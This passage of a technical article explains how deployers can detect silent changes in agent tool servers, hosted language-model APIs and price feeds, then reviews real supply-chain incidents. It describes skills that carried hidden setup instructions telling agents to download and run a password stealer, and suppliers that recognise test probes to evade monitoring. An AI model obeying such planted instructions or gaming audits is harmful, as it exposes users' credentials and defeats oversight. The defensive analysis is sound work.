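Since a few servers make most of the changes, an auditor might save effort by rechecking only those. Bharti tested this by ranking servers on their changes in the first 44 or 60 days, selecting the top 5 percent, and counting how many of the servers that changed later were among them. For description changes, the selection included 19 to 22 percent of the later-changing servers that existed at the time of the ranking. About half of the servers that changed had joined the registry after the ranking, so the selection included only 9 to 12 percent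 of all those that changed.

Past changes help predict future ones. Among servers that changed their description in the first half of the study, 13.8 percent did so again in the second half, compared with 2.8 percent of the others. But only 613 of 12,193 servers changed their description in the first 44 days, so a 5 percent selection, which holds 609 servers, can include nearly all of them. A larger selection would add servers with no earlier changes to rank them by.

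Bharti recommends rechecking a description as soon as its hash changes, which would mean about 39 checks a day for the whole registry. A weekly review of every server would add about 2,700 a day. This workload matters to whoever audits the registry, but a company with four approved tool servers can check all four before each use.

Bharti's own scanner illustrates how audits go out of date. Of its 18,543 verdicts, 747 were about descriptions the registry no longer published. About half of those were already out of date when the scanner issued them, because it had read an old copy of the registry.

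### Changes the registry can't show

The registry's 72,606 version records contain no tool definitions, so neither Kraishan nor Bharti could see whether the definitions had changed. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPEvol-Bench*, instead recovered definitions from the published packages of 515 servers. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5 percent of the original tools and removed another 22.1 percent. The researchers kept only servers that they could get running, and these may not be typical.

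Such changes can disrupt an agent even when nobody intends harm. Liu and colleagues had a language model modify 123 servers in the ways they had observed, and gave agents the same tasks as before. The task scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell by about 14 percent. Adding or modifying tools caused most of the decline, while removing redundant ones had very little effect.

Package histories also miss some changes. The same release may install newer versions of the libraries it depends on, and *ProbeID* (2026) describes seven tools whose answers changed while every recorded server version stayed the same.

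### Servers that disappear

Many servers listed in the registry don't work. Afsar drew 400 at random from those that users install on their own machines through npm, a public collection of software packages, and tried to start each one once. Of these, 48.8 percent started and responded, 37.5 percent never started, and 13.3 percent needed credentials. In a hand-picked group of 24 servers, 66.7 percent worked, so surveys of well-known servers overstate how much of the registry works.

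Estimates of how quickly remote servers disappear vary widely.

| Survey | Servers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Padilla | 464 found through eleven sources | 41.6% gone after three days |
| Wang and colleagues | 1,000 random remote servers from the official registry | Unreachable share rose from 4.0% to 11.9% in a month |
| Liu and colleagues | 1,869 repositories with servers on the hosting platform Smithery | Availability fell from 72.7% to 52.0% over 12 weeks |

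Padilla's search included demonstrations and temporary test servers on free hosting platforms, which people often run for only a few hours. Padilla also counted a server as gone if it no longer answered as a valid tool server, so the count could include servers that had started to require a login.

Wang and colleagues checked only servers in the official registry. In November 2026 they couldn't reach 119 of them, 47 of which were on a single host. Excluding that host, about 4 percent of the servers that had responded in October no longer did (38 of 913). A haulage company choosing an established supplier should probably expect a rate closer to this than to Padilla's, though one host's failure can still make many servers unreachable at once.

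An abandoned server is a security risk if someone else can take over its address. OX Security, which sells security products, examined 15,465 public servers on 5,095 hostnames and reported the results in The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026). About 2.3 percent of the hostnames no longer led to a server. Six were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year.

Six domains is a small number, but each is cheap to take over, and the buyer would receive requests from any agent still set up to use the old server. Pinning the host wouldn't help, because the address stays the same. If the buyer also copied the old tool definition exactly, the copy's hash would match the approved one.

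## Detecting that a service has silently changed

Hashing a tool's definition doesn't reveal changes to the service behind it, so the deployer has to look for those in the tool's answers. Testing the answers can't reveal harm that never shows in them, or a change that affects only queries the deployer doesn't send. But many silent changes do show up in answers the deployer can test, and the right test for those depends on how much the answers should vary. A unit converter should give the same result every time, a language model words its replies differently between runs, and a diesel price should change over time.

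### Replaying recorded queries

*ProbeID*, a paper from October 2026, describes a method for tools whose answers are mostly repeatable. When the deployer approves a tool, a program reads the tool's input format and generates test queries, called probes, from extreme values, fixed lists of options, and optional fields both filled in and left out. It stores each probe with the tool's answer. Later it resends a secret random selection of the probes.

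Before comparing the new answers with the stored ones, the program removes fields that change on every call, such as timestamps and request numbers, and puts the rest in a fixed order. It then measures the distance between the answers in each pair, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different), and averages the distances. If the average is too large, the program abstains, meaning that it does not vouch for the tool. When several tools match the approved description, it picks the one whose answers are closest to the stored ones, but abstains if the second-closest tool is almost as close.

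Removing the changing fields prevents many false alarms, but it can also hide real changes. If the program drops the timestamp from a diesel price quote, it can't detect that the service has started sending old quotes.

The paper proves that the closest tool is the right one with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of probes m satisfies

m > (2/γ²) ln(2(n + k)/δ)

Here n + k is the number of candidate tools (n listed tools and up to k impostors), γ is the smallest gap in average distance between the right tool and any wrong one, and δ is the allowed probability of error. With nine candidates and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is ln 360, or about 5.89. For a deployer checking a single service it already uses, the paper's rule leads to the same formula with n + k = 1.

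| Gap in behaviour γ | Probes needed, nine candidates | Probes needed, one service |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 1,178 | 738 |

The number of candidates has little effect because the formula takes its logarithm, so doubling it from nine to 18 raises the number of probes only from 48 to 53. The formula squares the gap, which therefore has a large effect. Large answers make the gap smaller because one altered field in a reply with hundreds of fields barely changes the average.

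The proof assumes that each probe's result is independent of the others, which isn't true of a tool that keeps state between calls. In the paper's example, a counter adds one on every call, so even the genuine tool never matches its recorded results and the program always abstains. Starting a fresh copy of the counter for each check solved the problem. The haulage company can't do that with a dealer's ordering service, and it can't place trial orders for diesel either. Unless the dealer offers a test mode, the company would have to limit its probes to harmless queries, such as requests for a quotation.

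### Replacements that always passed

*ProbeID* tested its method on an agent by replacing four tool servers with altered versions under the same names and giving the agent 16 tasks. The agent received at least one wrong value in 15 of the tasks without the check and in nine with it. The check never refused a genuine tool. Every task counted as completed in every condition, so a deployer who monitored only task completion would not have noticed the replacements.

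The wrong values that still got through came from two tools that passed no matter how many probes the program sent. One did calculations on a stored table of numbers. The probes referred to tables that nobody had stored, so the genuine and altered versions of the tool both replied that the table didn't exist. The other tool's input format allowed only seven different probes, and none of them used a conversion the researchers had altered. A deployer could probably close gaps like these by hand-writing a few probes that copy what its agent does, such as storing a table and then querying it.

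A simpler comparison, which counts each pair of answers as either identical or different, worked about as well. With 32 probes per check, it let through 22 wrong values and used 8,412 probe calls. The graded distance, with up to 512 probes, let through 20 and used 126,428 calls. It treats two replies as similar when most of the content is unchanged, which helps with noisy tools but makes a single wrong number in a long reply harder to detect.

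### Eleven weeks of real tools

The same researchers recorded the answers of 59 tools on 16 published servers, fixed each server to an exact version, and sent the same queries eleven times over eleven weeks. The answers of seven tools changed by more than their normal variation. Three of these tools reported the weather, so their answers were supposed to change. Another recommended pages of Amazon's cloud documentation, and its answers drifted from the original record until, by day 55, they no longer matched it at all. The answers of two other tools on that server never changed. The last three tools' answers changed in a single step when the researchers reinstalled the servers and a newer library changed the wording of error messages.

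None of these changes looked malicious, and only the recommender's would be likely to affect an agent's work. A deployer running the same checks would also have had to investigate three false alarms, because the checks flagged ten tools in total. One false alarm came from a renamed folder on the researchers' own computer, and the other two came from tools that had never worked in their set-up.

The researchers also applied a fixed rule, with at most 32 probes per tool, to the final round. It caught only three of the seven changes. Three of the four it missed were in tools with a single recorded probe. With one probe and δ = 0.05, the rule's threshold is about 1.36. The distance can't exceed 1, so a tool with one probe always passes.

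### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Many services now contain a language model, and the agent itself often runs on one that another company hosts. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) drew wide attention to how much a hosted model can change. It compared the answers that the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 gave to the same questions. In the study's first release, GPT-4's score on identifying whether each of 500 numbers was prime fell from 97.6 to 2.4 percent (Scientific American, *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*).

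All 500 numbers were prime, so a model could score 100 percent by always answering yes. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* reports another test with 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version nearly always guessed prime, and the June version nearly always guessed composite. The essay argues that a change in behaviour is not a loss of ability. A model gets its abilities from an expensive first stage of training that companies don't repeat. The cheaper fine-tuning that follows influences which abilities it shows in response to a particular prompt.

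Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers of their own. On the mixed set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 percent in March to 51.1 percent in June, about what a model would score by calling every number composite. GPT-3.5 improved over the same months, from 49.6 to 76.2 percent. Pure guessing would not easily explain GPT-4's March score. The essay and the revised study may disagree partly because they used different numbers. The essay excluded composites with a factor below 30, whereas the revised study drew on all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, at least half of which are even. The prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, which the June version of GPT-4 mostly omitted, so its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four.

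Either way, a deployer whose agent depends on the old behaviour has a problem, and according to the essay, too, such changes can break products built on a hosted model. But this case was easy to study because OpenAI offered the two versions side by side under separate dates. When a change is silent, the deployer doesn't know whether there are two versions to compare, or when to compare them.

### Comparing two batches of answers

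A model's answers vary, so one different answer doesn't show that the service has changed. A two-sample test compares a batch of earlier observations with a batch of recent ones and estimates how often a difference at least as large would arise if nothing had changed. One version, the permutation test, pools both batches, splits the pool at random into two new batches many times, and counts how often the new batches differ at least as much as the original two.

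Very small batches of answers can't provide strong evidence that a service has changed. Six answers can be split into an earlier and a recent batch of three in 20 ways. Even if every recent answer is longer than every earlier one, a separation this clear, in either direction, would occur by chance in two of the 20 splits, or 10 percent of the time. With ten answers in each batch there are 184,756 splits, so the same separation would occur by chance only about once in 92,000 times.

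*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to token probabilities. Before a model writes a token, it computes a probability for every token it could write, and some services return the logarithms of the highest ones. The researchers sent the single letter "x", requested one token in reply, and compared the average log probabilities of two batches. These values fluctuate slightly even when the model is unchanged, because they depend on the hardware and on other customers' requests at the time. In tests on models the researchers had altered themselves, the method detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning.

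The researchers then sent the prompt "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints, each of which is one provider's version of one model. They found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers, but none at the 19 OpenAI endpoints. Thirty-four of the suspected changes were in models with public weights, which users might expect to stay the same. No provider confirmed any of the changes. Two replied that they couldn't share details, and two others didn't reply.

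The main restriction is that only 23 percent of the endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by much of the same group, removes this restriction. Its method uses prompts for which two first words are almost equally likely, so the answer varies even at the setting where the model should always choose the likelier one. A tiny change to the model shifts the output toward one of the two words. The deployer finds these prompts by sending short random inputs three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer.

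The check then repeats five of these prompts three times each. If a prompt's two answers are equally likely, all three repetitions will agree a quarter of the time even if the model hasn't changed, so agreement on one prompt is weak evidence of a change. This would happen for all five prompts in only about one in 1,000 checks. The researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A public change log confirmed one of them, in which the provider Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a quite different one.

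Both methods react to any change, including new hardware that makes no practical difference. Neither measures whether the agent's work has got better or worse.

### Honest differences that look like cheating

A deployer may also want to know whether a provider is serving the model it advertises. If the model's weights are public, the deployer can run a trusted copy and compare its answers with the provider's. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to do this. For each prompt, the test scores one answer from the provider and many from the trusted copy, then records where the provider's answer ranks among them. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so an excess of high or low ranks points to a different model.

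Honest providers fail tests like this too. They may use a different temperature (the setting that controls how random the answers are), discourage repetition, or add their own standing instructions, usually without documenting it. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, October 2026) raised the thresholds of older tests until such variations no longer triggered them. In its main comparisons, the older tests could then no longer detect substitutions. With 200 requests, the rank test and one other never detected an endpoint that answered a tenth of its requests with a substitute model.

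API-TAIL relies on a difference between honest settings, which shift all the answers a little, and occasional substitution, which makes a few answers very odd and leaves most unchanged. It scores how unlikely each answer is under the trusted copy, in standard deviations from the value expected for that copy's own text. It then adjusts one temperature for the whole batch so that the scores centre on zero, which removes most of the honest variation, and counts the answers that still score above 3. The threshold for that count is set by the least favourable of 16 to 19 simulated honest configurations.

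API-TAIL's highest false alarm rate on 26 honest endpoints was 6.9 percent. When a substitute model answered 10 percent of 200 requests, API-TAIL detected it at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. In one of the other three, where the substitute was an older release of the same model and the answers were of ordinary length, API-TAIL never detected it, even with 400 requests. The tests simulated substitution by mixing real answers from one model with locally generated answers from another, so real dishonest providers might be easier or harder to catch. Deployers can't use the method on Claude or GPT models, because they don't have trusted copies of those models to run.

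### Many configurations under one name

OpenAI has given developers a more direct signal, a code called the system fingerprint that is meant to identify the configuration behind each answer. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of these codes for six OpenAI model names between March and May 2026, keeping the prompt, settings and account the same. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes, and the most common code never accounted for more than 19 percent of a name's answers. The codes also varied for names that include a date, which developers choose because they expect a fixed version.

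OpenAI assigns these codes itself, though, and nobody outside the company knows exactly what makes one change. The dated model gpt-4o-2024-08-06 returned 129 codes in this study, yet the log probability study detected no change in the same model between June and December 2025. The two studies covered different periods, and the log probability study was designed to ignore small shifts, but the most likely explanation is that most new codes reflect differences in servers or software that hardly affect the answers. An alarm on every new code would be useless, and OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated.

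### Quality loss that the supplier didn't intend

Suppliers can miss their own changes to a service. In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* described three faults in how the company ran Claude. From 5 August, some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. The share was 0.8 percent at first, but a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic raised it to 16 percent in the worst hour of 31 August. The other two faults inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and sometimes discarded the most probable next word.

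Anthropic started investigating in late August, after users began complaining more often, and corrected the routing on 4 September. Its tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and partly because the test scores were noisy. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

A customer would have had trouble detecting the fault too. At a fault rate of 0.8 percent, a customer needs 373 independent queries for a 95 percent chance of seeing even one faulty answer, compared with 18 queries at 16 percent. The queries weren't independent, since a user sent to the wrong server tended to stay there, so most customers never saw the fault while a few saw it repeatedly. An agent that makes many calls is more exposed than a person who asks one question. If 0.8 percent of calls go wrong independently, a task with 100 calls has a 55 percent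 chance of at least one faulty call.

An average can mislead when checking whether a service has changed. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured the average and extreme deviations of seven hosted versions of DeepSeek models from a trusted one. Neither measure was closely related to scores on a set of exam questions. But where the extreme deviations were large, success on long computer tasks declined as the tasks exposed the agent to more of the model's output. This would be expected if a single bad stretch of output can ruin a long task, though seven versions are too few to settle the matter.

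Where the deployer tests matters as much as how often. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced another decline to three changes in its coding product and related tools. The underlying model service was unaffected. One of the changes was a fault that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, but only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Daily probes sent straight to the model would have missed this fault, as would short test sessions in the product. A probe has to follow the same route as the real work and sometimes last as long.

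### Checks for a live feed

For a diesel price, the deployer can check properties that should hold whatever the price is, since it can't compare today's answer with a recorded one. The limits in this table are examples, and a company would set its own from past data.

| Check | Rule | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | The time stamp is at most 30 minutes old | A feed that has stopped | An old price with a new time stamp |
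| Format | The reply has a number, in euros per litre | A labelled switch to dollars | Tax newly included in the price |
| Range | The price is within 10% of the last accepted one | A jump from €0.80 to €0.90 | A jump from €0.80 to €0.82 |
| Second source | The price is within 2% of another feed | A jump to €0.82 in one feed only | An error that both feeds share |

A genuine price jump will also fail the range check, so when a price fails, it is better to consult the second source, or a person, than to reject the price.

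Many feeds also supply past prices, which should stay the same. The company could record last month's prices and request them again every week, just as it would replay probes to a unit converter. If the vendor starts including tax or changes its units, the old prices may change too, and the difference would be obvious. This check misses changes that the vendor applies only to new prices, and it may raise a false alarm when a vendor corrects past prices for good reasons.

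### A bias too small to see in one reading

Suppose the feed normally differs from the second source by a random amount with a standard deviation of €0.004 a litre. The feed then starts reporting prices that are €0.006, or 1.5 standard deviations, too high. That error is 0.75 percent of the price, so it passes every check in the table, but it can cost the company €180 on each order of 30,000 litres.

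The cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, detects such a bias by adding up small deviations until they become conspicuous. Chauvin and colleagues mention it as an option for hosted models that they hadn't tried. It starts from S₀ = 0 and updates a running total with each reading:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k)

For the diesel feed, x_t is the difference between the two sources at reading t, minus its usual average, then divided by its usual standard deviation. At each reading, the deployer adds x_t minus an allowance k to a running total, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a chosen limit. Using the difference rather than the price keeps an ordinary market rise from setting off the alarm.

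A common choice for k is half the bias one wants to detect, which here is 0.75. While the feed is honest, x_t averages zero and the allowance keeps pulling the total back towards zero. Once the feed is biased, x_t averages 1.5 and the total grows by about 0.75 per reading:

0.75, 1.50, 2.25, 3.00, 3.75, 4.50, 5.25

With the alarm threshold at 5, the test detects the bias after about seven readings, though random noise will make detection a little earlier or later.

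An alarm on any single reading more than three standard deviations too high would take about 15 readings on average to catch the same bias, and would give a false alarm about once in 740 readings. The cumulative sum gives one false alarm in roughly 9,000 readings, by a standard approximation, or about one a year if the company reads the feed every hour. These figures assume independent, normally distributed differences. If one source regularly updates later than the other, errors will come in runs and false alarms will be more frequent.

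How often the company reads the feed matters more than fine-tuning k. Seven readings take seven hours if the agent checks hourly, but seven weeks if it checks only when it buys, by which time the bias could have cost €1,260. With the same settings, a smaller bias of half a standard deviation would take around 140 readings to detect, although it would cost only €60 an order. The test as written catches only prices that are too high, so a company that also wants to catch low ones needs a second total with the sign of x_t reversed.

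### False alarms and the cost of checking

A false alarm rate that looks low for one test can produce too many false alarms when a deployer tests often. Suppose a deployer checks four services every day, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm on each check. It would average 73 false alarms a year. The endpoints in the log probability study changed an average of 0.86 times a year, so four services would have three or four real changes a year in total. About 19 in 20 alarms would be false, and the people receiving them would soon stop investigating them.

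Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent leaves one or two false alarms a year and requires only modest extra probing. For a single service and a gap of 0.5, the ProbeID formula requires 61 probes instead of 30. Another remedy is to wait until a change persists, as the study of undecided prompts did by requiring at least four days on either side of the change. Waiting is better suited to detecting a gradual decline in quality than to protecting a payment that is about to go out.

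Monitoring costs vary widely. At GPT-4.1 rates, Chauvin and colleagues' hourly log probability checks cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods that need much more text. Hourly checks with the undecided prompts would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year. An API-TAIL audit of 200 requests costs less than $0.16 and takes a few minutes on a graphics processor. The full ProbeID check averaged 502 calls per decision, which can take minutes on a slow tool and would cost about $5 if the supplier charged a cent per call. It makes sense to run a cheap check all the time and use the expensive ones only when it raises an alarm.

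Wu and colleagues point out that text alone can't prove which part of a service changed or whether anyone meant to change it. After an alarm, the deployer has to decide whether the new behaviour is acceptable and, if it is, record new reference answers, since the old ones would keep triggering the alarm.

### Suppliers that recognise probes

A provider that can distinguish tests from ordinary use can pass the tests while changing the service for all other requests. Wu and colleagues describe a provider that sends suspected tests to the genuine model and all other traffic to a cheaper one. If the test questions are published, the provider can recognize them with a simple lookup. Keeping the questions secret makes them useful for longer, but each test reveals some of them to the provider.

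Probes are much better at catching an impostor while they remain secret. Suppose an impostor answers 90 percent of a tool's probes correctly and doesn't know which ones the deployer will pick. Its chance of passing 32 randomly chosen probes is 0.9³², or about 3 percent. An impostor that has already seen the probes can pass every time. In its agent experiment, *ProbeID* used the entire stored set at every check, so a supplier keeping logs could have learned all the probes from a single check.

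Very short or strange queries are also easy for a supplier to spot, and the cheapest tests of hosted models depend on them. A supplier can block such queries without meaning to evade a test. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 models used through OpenRouter, which ruled out the one-token check there. Zhu and colleagues designed their test to look like normal traffic by using ordinary questions and asking each one once. Ristea and Mavroudis also propose varying the accounts, locations and patterns of use, but they accept that a supplier that can identify the probes can defeat any test that relies on them.

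Every diesel price the agent uses also goes into the cumulative sum, so the vendor has no separate test traffic to recognise. The vendor could still report correct prices all week and false ones only at the hour when the company usually orders, so the second-source check matters most at that hour.

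## Incidents involving agent tools and live data feeds

Researchers tested most of these safeguards on attacks and changes they had made themselves. Real incidents show what attackers and careless engineers do, and let readers ask which check would have caught each incident.

### An email server that copied the mail

The tool server postmark-mcp let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. Developers downloaded it from npm, where it had the same name as Postmark's official server on GitHub. Its publisher had no connection with Postmark and had copied the company's code.

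The package's first 15 versions worked normally. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the publisher controlled. Koi, the security company that discovered this, warns of tools that behave well for months before they become malicious. This package's clean record was much shorter. According to The Hacker News (2025), the publisher first uploaded it on 15 September 2025 and released version 1.0.16 two days later.

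Koi's monitoring software flagged the change. The company asked the publisher to explain it, but the publisher didn't reply and deleted the package from npm, which didn't remove the copies already installed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates Koi's report to 25 September, eight days after the release of version 1.0.16.

The amount of email stolen is mostly guesswork. Koi estimates 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, assuming that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, that each belonged to a different organisation, and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total, and some downloads of any package come from automated systems.

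Checking the publisher would have been enough to avoid the package, because Postmark had never published its server on npm and the company's documentation didn't list the package. Hashing the tool's definition wouldn't have helped, because the new line was in the server's code and not in the definition. Limiting the server's network access would probably have failed too, since the blind copies went out through Postmark along with the originals. A deployer could have caught the change by sending a test email after each update and checking the recipients in the mail log.

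### Skills that became hostile after listing

A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with programs, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces a set of skills copied from Paperclip, a popular AI tool. On 2 July 2026, someone copied Paperclip's entire source code into a GitHub organisation called getpaperclipai, whereas the real organisation is paperclipai. By 5 July the copied skills were on skills.sh, Vercel's public directory, and still identical to the harmless originals.

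On 11 July the attacker added a setup document to the skills, with instructions for agents to download a program from the attacker's server, run it and delete it. On a Mac or Unix machine, the program searched 127 locations for passwords and keys. Agents opened the setup document only when they needed to install or start Paperclip, and some skills led to it through another skill. The main file of each skill still described only legitimate work, so a reviewer who read only that file would have found nothing wrong.

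The hostile version stayed up for 22 days. Zenity Labs found it late on 1 August while running a large batch of skills in isolation to prepare for a conference talk, and Vercel and GitHub removed everything within 12 hours of hearing from the researchers. The same attacker had also uploaded two packages to PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. Outside researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within one hour. Three uploads are a small sample, but the difference suggests that far fewer people were inspecting the skills directory than PyPI.

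Nobody knows how many people the skills harmed. The directory's counters showed more than 1.7 million installs across all the skills, but that total counts the same user repeatedly. One skill already showed 2,264 installs three days after the attacker made the copy, which is another reason to doubt that the counter reflects the number of people.

A deployer who approved the skills before 11 July could have caught the change with a hash that covered every file in the folder. Anyone who first installed them on 12 July would have hashed the hostile version as the approved one, and the clearest warning was the extra "get" in the organisation's name. A hash also couldn't cover the downloaded program, which the attacker could replace at any time. A sandbox that allowed connections only to approved addresses would have blocked both the download and the theft.

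### Servers that attacked on start-up

The security company Apiiro found that two tool servers on GitHub installed malware, according to The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026). The servers were presented as a way for an agent to check a trader's points on Lighter and Aster, two cryptocurrency exchanges where traders earn points towards free tokens.

The people behind the servers had made their projects look popular. Of the 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on their repositories, 1,222 looked like fakes created in batches, and a bot had written all but 104 of the 26,511 code updates. One of their repositories came first in 18 of the 54 GitHub searches that Apiiro tried.

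In Apiiro's test on a Windows computer, the malware started as soon as the agent launched the server, and it fetched its main program about 18 seconds later. One part stole data such as saved browser passwords, and another replaced any cryptocurrency address the user copied with one of the attackers' own. An approval prompt for tool calls would have come too late. A scan of the tool definitions would also have come too late, because a client has to start a local server before it can request them.

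ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) reports that the operation had been running since at least April 2026. When Apiiro reported on it on 26 November, it included 36 live repositories, most of them trading bots and wallet tools rather than tool servers. GitHub had removed 17 repositories by then, but the operators were still adding new ones two days later.

The attackers' 23 wallets had received about $49,900, excluding transfers between the attackers. That total covers the whole operation, so the two tool servers may have brought in very little of it. The total also excludes whatever the attackers did with stolen passwords. Apiiro published no count of victims.

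Hashing would not have helped, since the servers were hostile from the start, and scanners of package collections missed them because users copied the code straight from GitHub. Users needed to check whether the exchanges themselves offered these servers, or run them first on a machine that held no passwords or wallets. Asking an AI assistant to recommend a server isn't a substitute for these checks. In tests by Island, another security company, Claude Code, Gemini and ChatGPT all suggested malicious repositories from a similar campaign without being given a link.

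### The LiteLLM package

Users of those three tools could have discovered that they were dealing with an impostor, but LiteLLM was a genuine library. It lets a program use many companies' language models through one interface, and developers download it about 3 million times a day, according to InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026).

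On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two versions of LiteLLM that stole passwords and keys from any machine that ran them. They had first compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran in their release process. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the malicious releases to an access token exposed through Trivy.

Callum McMahon, an engineer at FutureSearch, was using Cursor, which started a tool server that depended on LiteLLM. The server didn't specify a safe version of LiteLLM, so it got the newest one. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) gives a timeline.

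| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:52 | The attackers upload version 1.82.8 |
| 10:58 | McMahon's tool server downloads it |
| 11:09 | He forces his frozen laptop to restart |
| 11:40 | He and Claude Code find the malware |
| 11:58 | He confirms that PyPI is still offering the package |
| 12:00 | He has alerted PyPI and LiteLLM |

McMahon noticed the malware only because the attackers had made a mistake. The malware ran every time Python started, and it also started Python, so it kept launching new copies of itself until about 11,000 processes had frozen the laptop. He asked Claude Code to investigate, and its first answer was that the strange processes weren't malware.

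LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the two versions were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39. But McMahon downloaded a fresh copy at 11:58, so they were available for at least 79 minutes. LiteLLM's advice is more cautious than its summary, and applies to anyone who installed or upgraded the package with pip before 16:00.

InfoQ reports more than 40,000 downloads of a compromised version. Estimates of the wider damage came in August. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* describes an archive of stolen files, found by the security company Hudson Rock, with data from the automated build systems of 2,488 business domains. Other reports, summarised by Corgea (2026), estimate that the two malicious versions may have exposed about 434,000 automated build pipelines and more than 2,500 organisations, but these figures are not counts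 of confirmed thefts. Stolen keys remain useful until someone cancels them. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reported in October that attackers had used one uncancelled key to steal more credentials and publish another malicious package.

Pinning would have prevented the infection. One project on McMahon's laptop had LiteLLM pinned to an old version and was safe, while the unpinned tool server on the same machine was infected within six minutes of the upload. LiteLLM's official container image also pinned its dependencies and was not affected.

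An automatic comparison with GitHub would also have worked, because the project had published no matching release there. Checking the download against the package's own file list would not have worked, because the attackers had added their malicious file and its hash to that list.

Waiting a day before installing any new release would have avoided this attack too. A day wouldn't have been long enough for the false Postmark server, which took eight days to expose, or for the Paperclip skills. Waiting also works only if other people install the release sooner and report what happens.

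None of this helps with a tool server that runs on the supplier's machines, because the deployer has no copy of the code to pin. The German web host Mittwald offered customers such a server for managing their accounts. According to *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026), an attacker found a flaw in the server and read customers' session tokens (temporary credentials that stand in for a password), and 56 customer projects were compromised. Customers probably couldn't have found the flaw by testing the server's answers. Their best protection would have been to limit the server's permissions when connecting it, as far as Mittwald allowed.

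### The Associated Press tweet of 2013

Live feeds misled automated programs before language models could use tools. On 23 April 2013, attackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report of two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. They had taken over the account after tricking staff with a fraudulent email. The Syrian Electronic Army, a hacking group, claimed responsibility.

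Some trading programs read news and social media and place orders within seconds. The Dow Jones index of US shares fell by about 1 percent in roughly two minutes, and recovered within a few more once the news agency's staff and the White House had denied the report. Companies in the S&P 500 index briefly lost about $136 billion of market value. Most of that loss was temporary and on paper, but anyone who sold at the bottom lost real money to whoever bought. It isn't clear how much of the selling came from programs rather than people.

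The message came from the agency's account, so it would have passed a check of its origin. Checking a second source would have caught it, because the agency's own news wire carried no such story. But a program that trades on headlines makes money by being faster than others, so its owner has a reason not to wait for confirmation. By contrast, the haulage company loses almost nothing if its agent waits ten minutes to order diesel.

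### A true report of a manipulated price

In the Mango Markets case, the price feed was correct. Mango Markets was a blockchain trading and lending service where customers could borrow against the value of their holdings. It took that value from a price oracle, which took its prices from three exchanges.

On 11 October 2022, a trader used two accounts to take both sides of a large bet on MNGO, Mango's token, which few people traded. He then bought large amounts of MNGO on all three exchanges, and its price rose about thirteenfold in half an hour. He borrowed about $110 million in other cryptocurrencies against the paper gains on the winning side of the bet and withdrew them. Mango's users soon noticed that the money was gone, and the trader later returned about $67 million under an agreement with them. A jury convicted him of fraud and market manipulation in 2024, and a judge overturned the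 convictions the following year.

Mango's team said afterwards that the oracles had worked as they should. Consulting more exchanges would have helped only if the trader couldn't afford to move the price on most of them. The theorem about medians guarantees only that the price falls within the range of the honest reports. Every report here was honest, but the trader had moved all the prices being reported.

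A range check that paused lending after any price move of more than, say, 50 percent would have stopped the withdrawals, though it would also have interrupted lending at times when a small token's price really did jump. Mango could also have limited how much anyone could borrow against a token with so few buyers. For the diesel agent, the equivalent risk is a local price based on a handful of deals, which one dealer could push up with a few purchases.

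### A missing multiplication

Feeds can also fail without an attack. Moonwell, another blockchain lending service, accepts several assets, including cbETH, a token that represents ether held on deposit. In February 2026 each cbETH was worth about 1.12 ether, or roughly $2,200. Moonwell's software had to multiply that exchange rate by the price of ether to get the dollar price. An update on 15 February left out the multiplication, so the software valued each token at $1.12.

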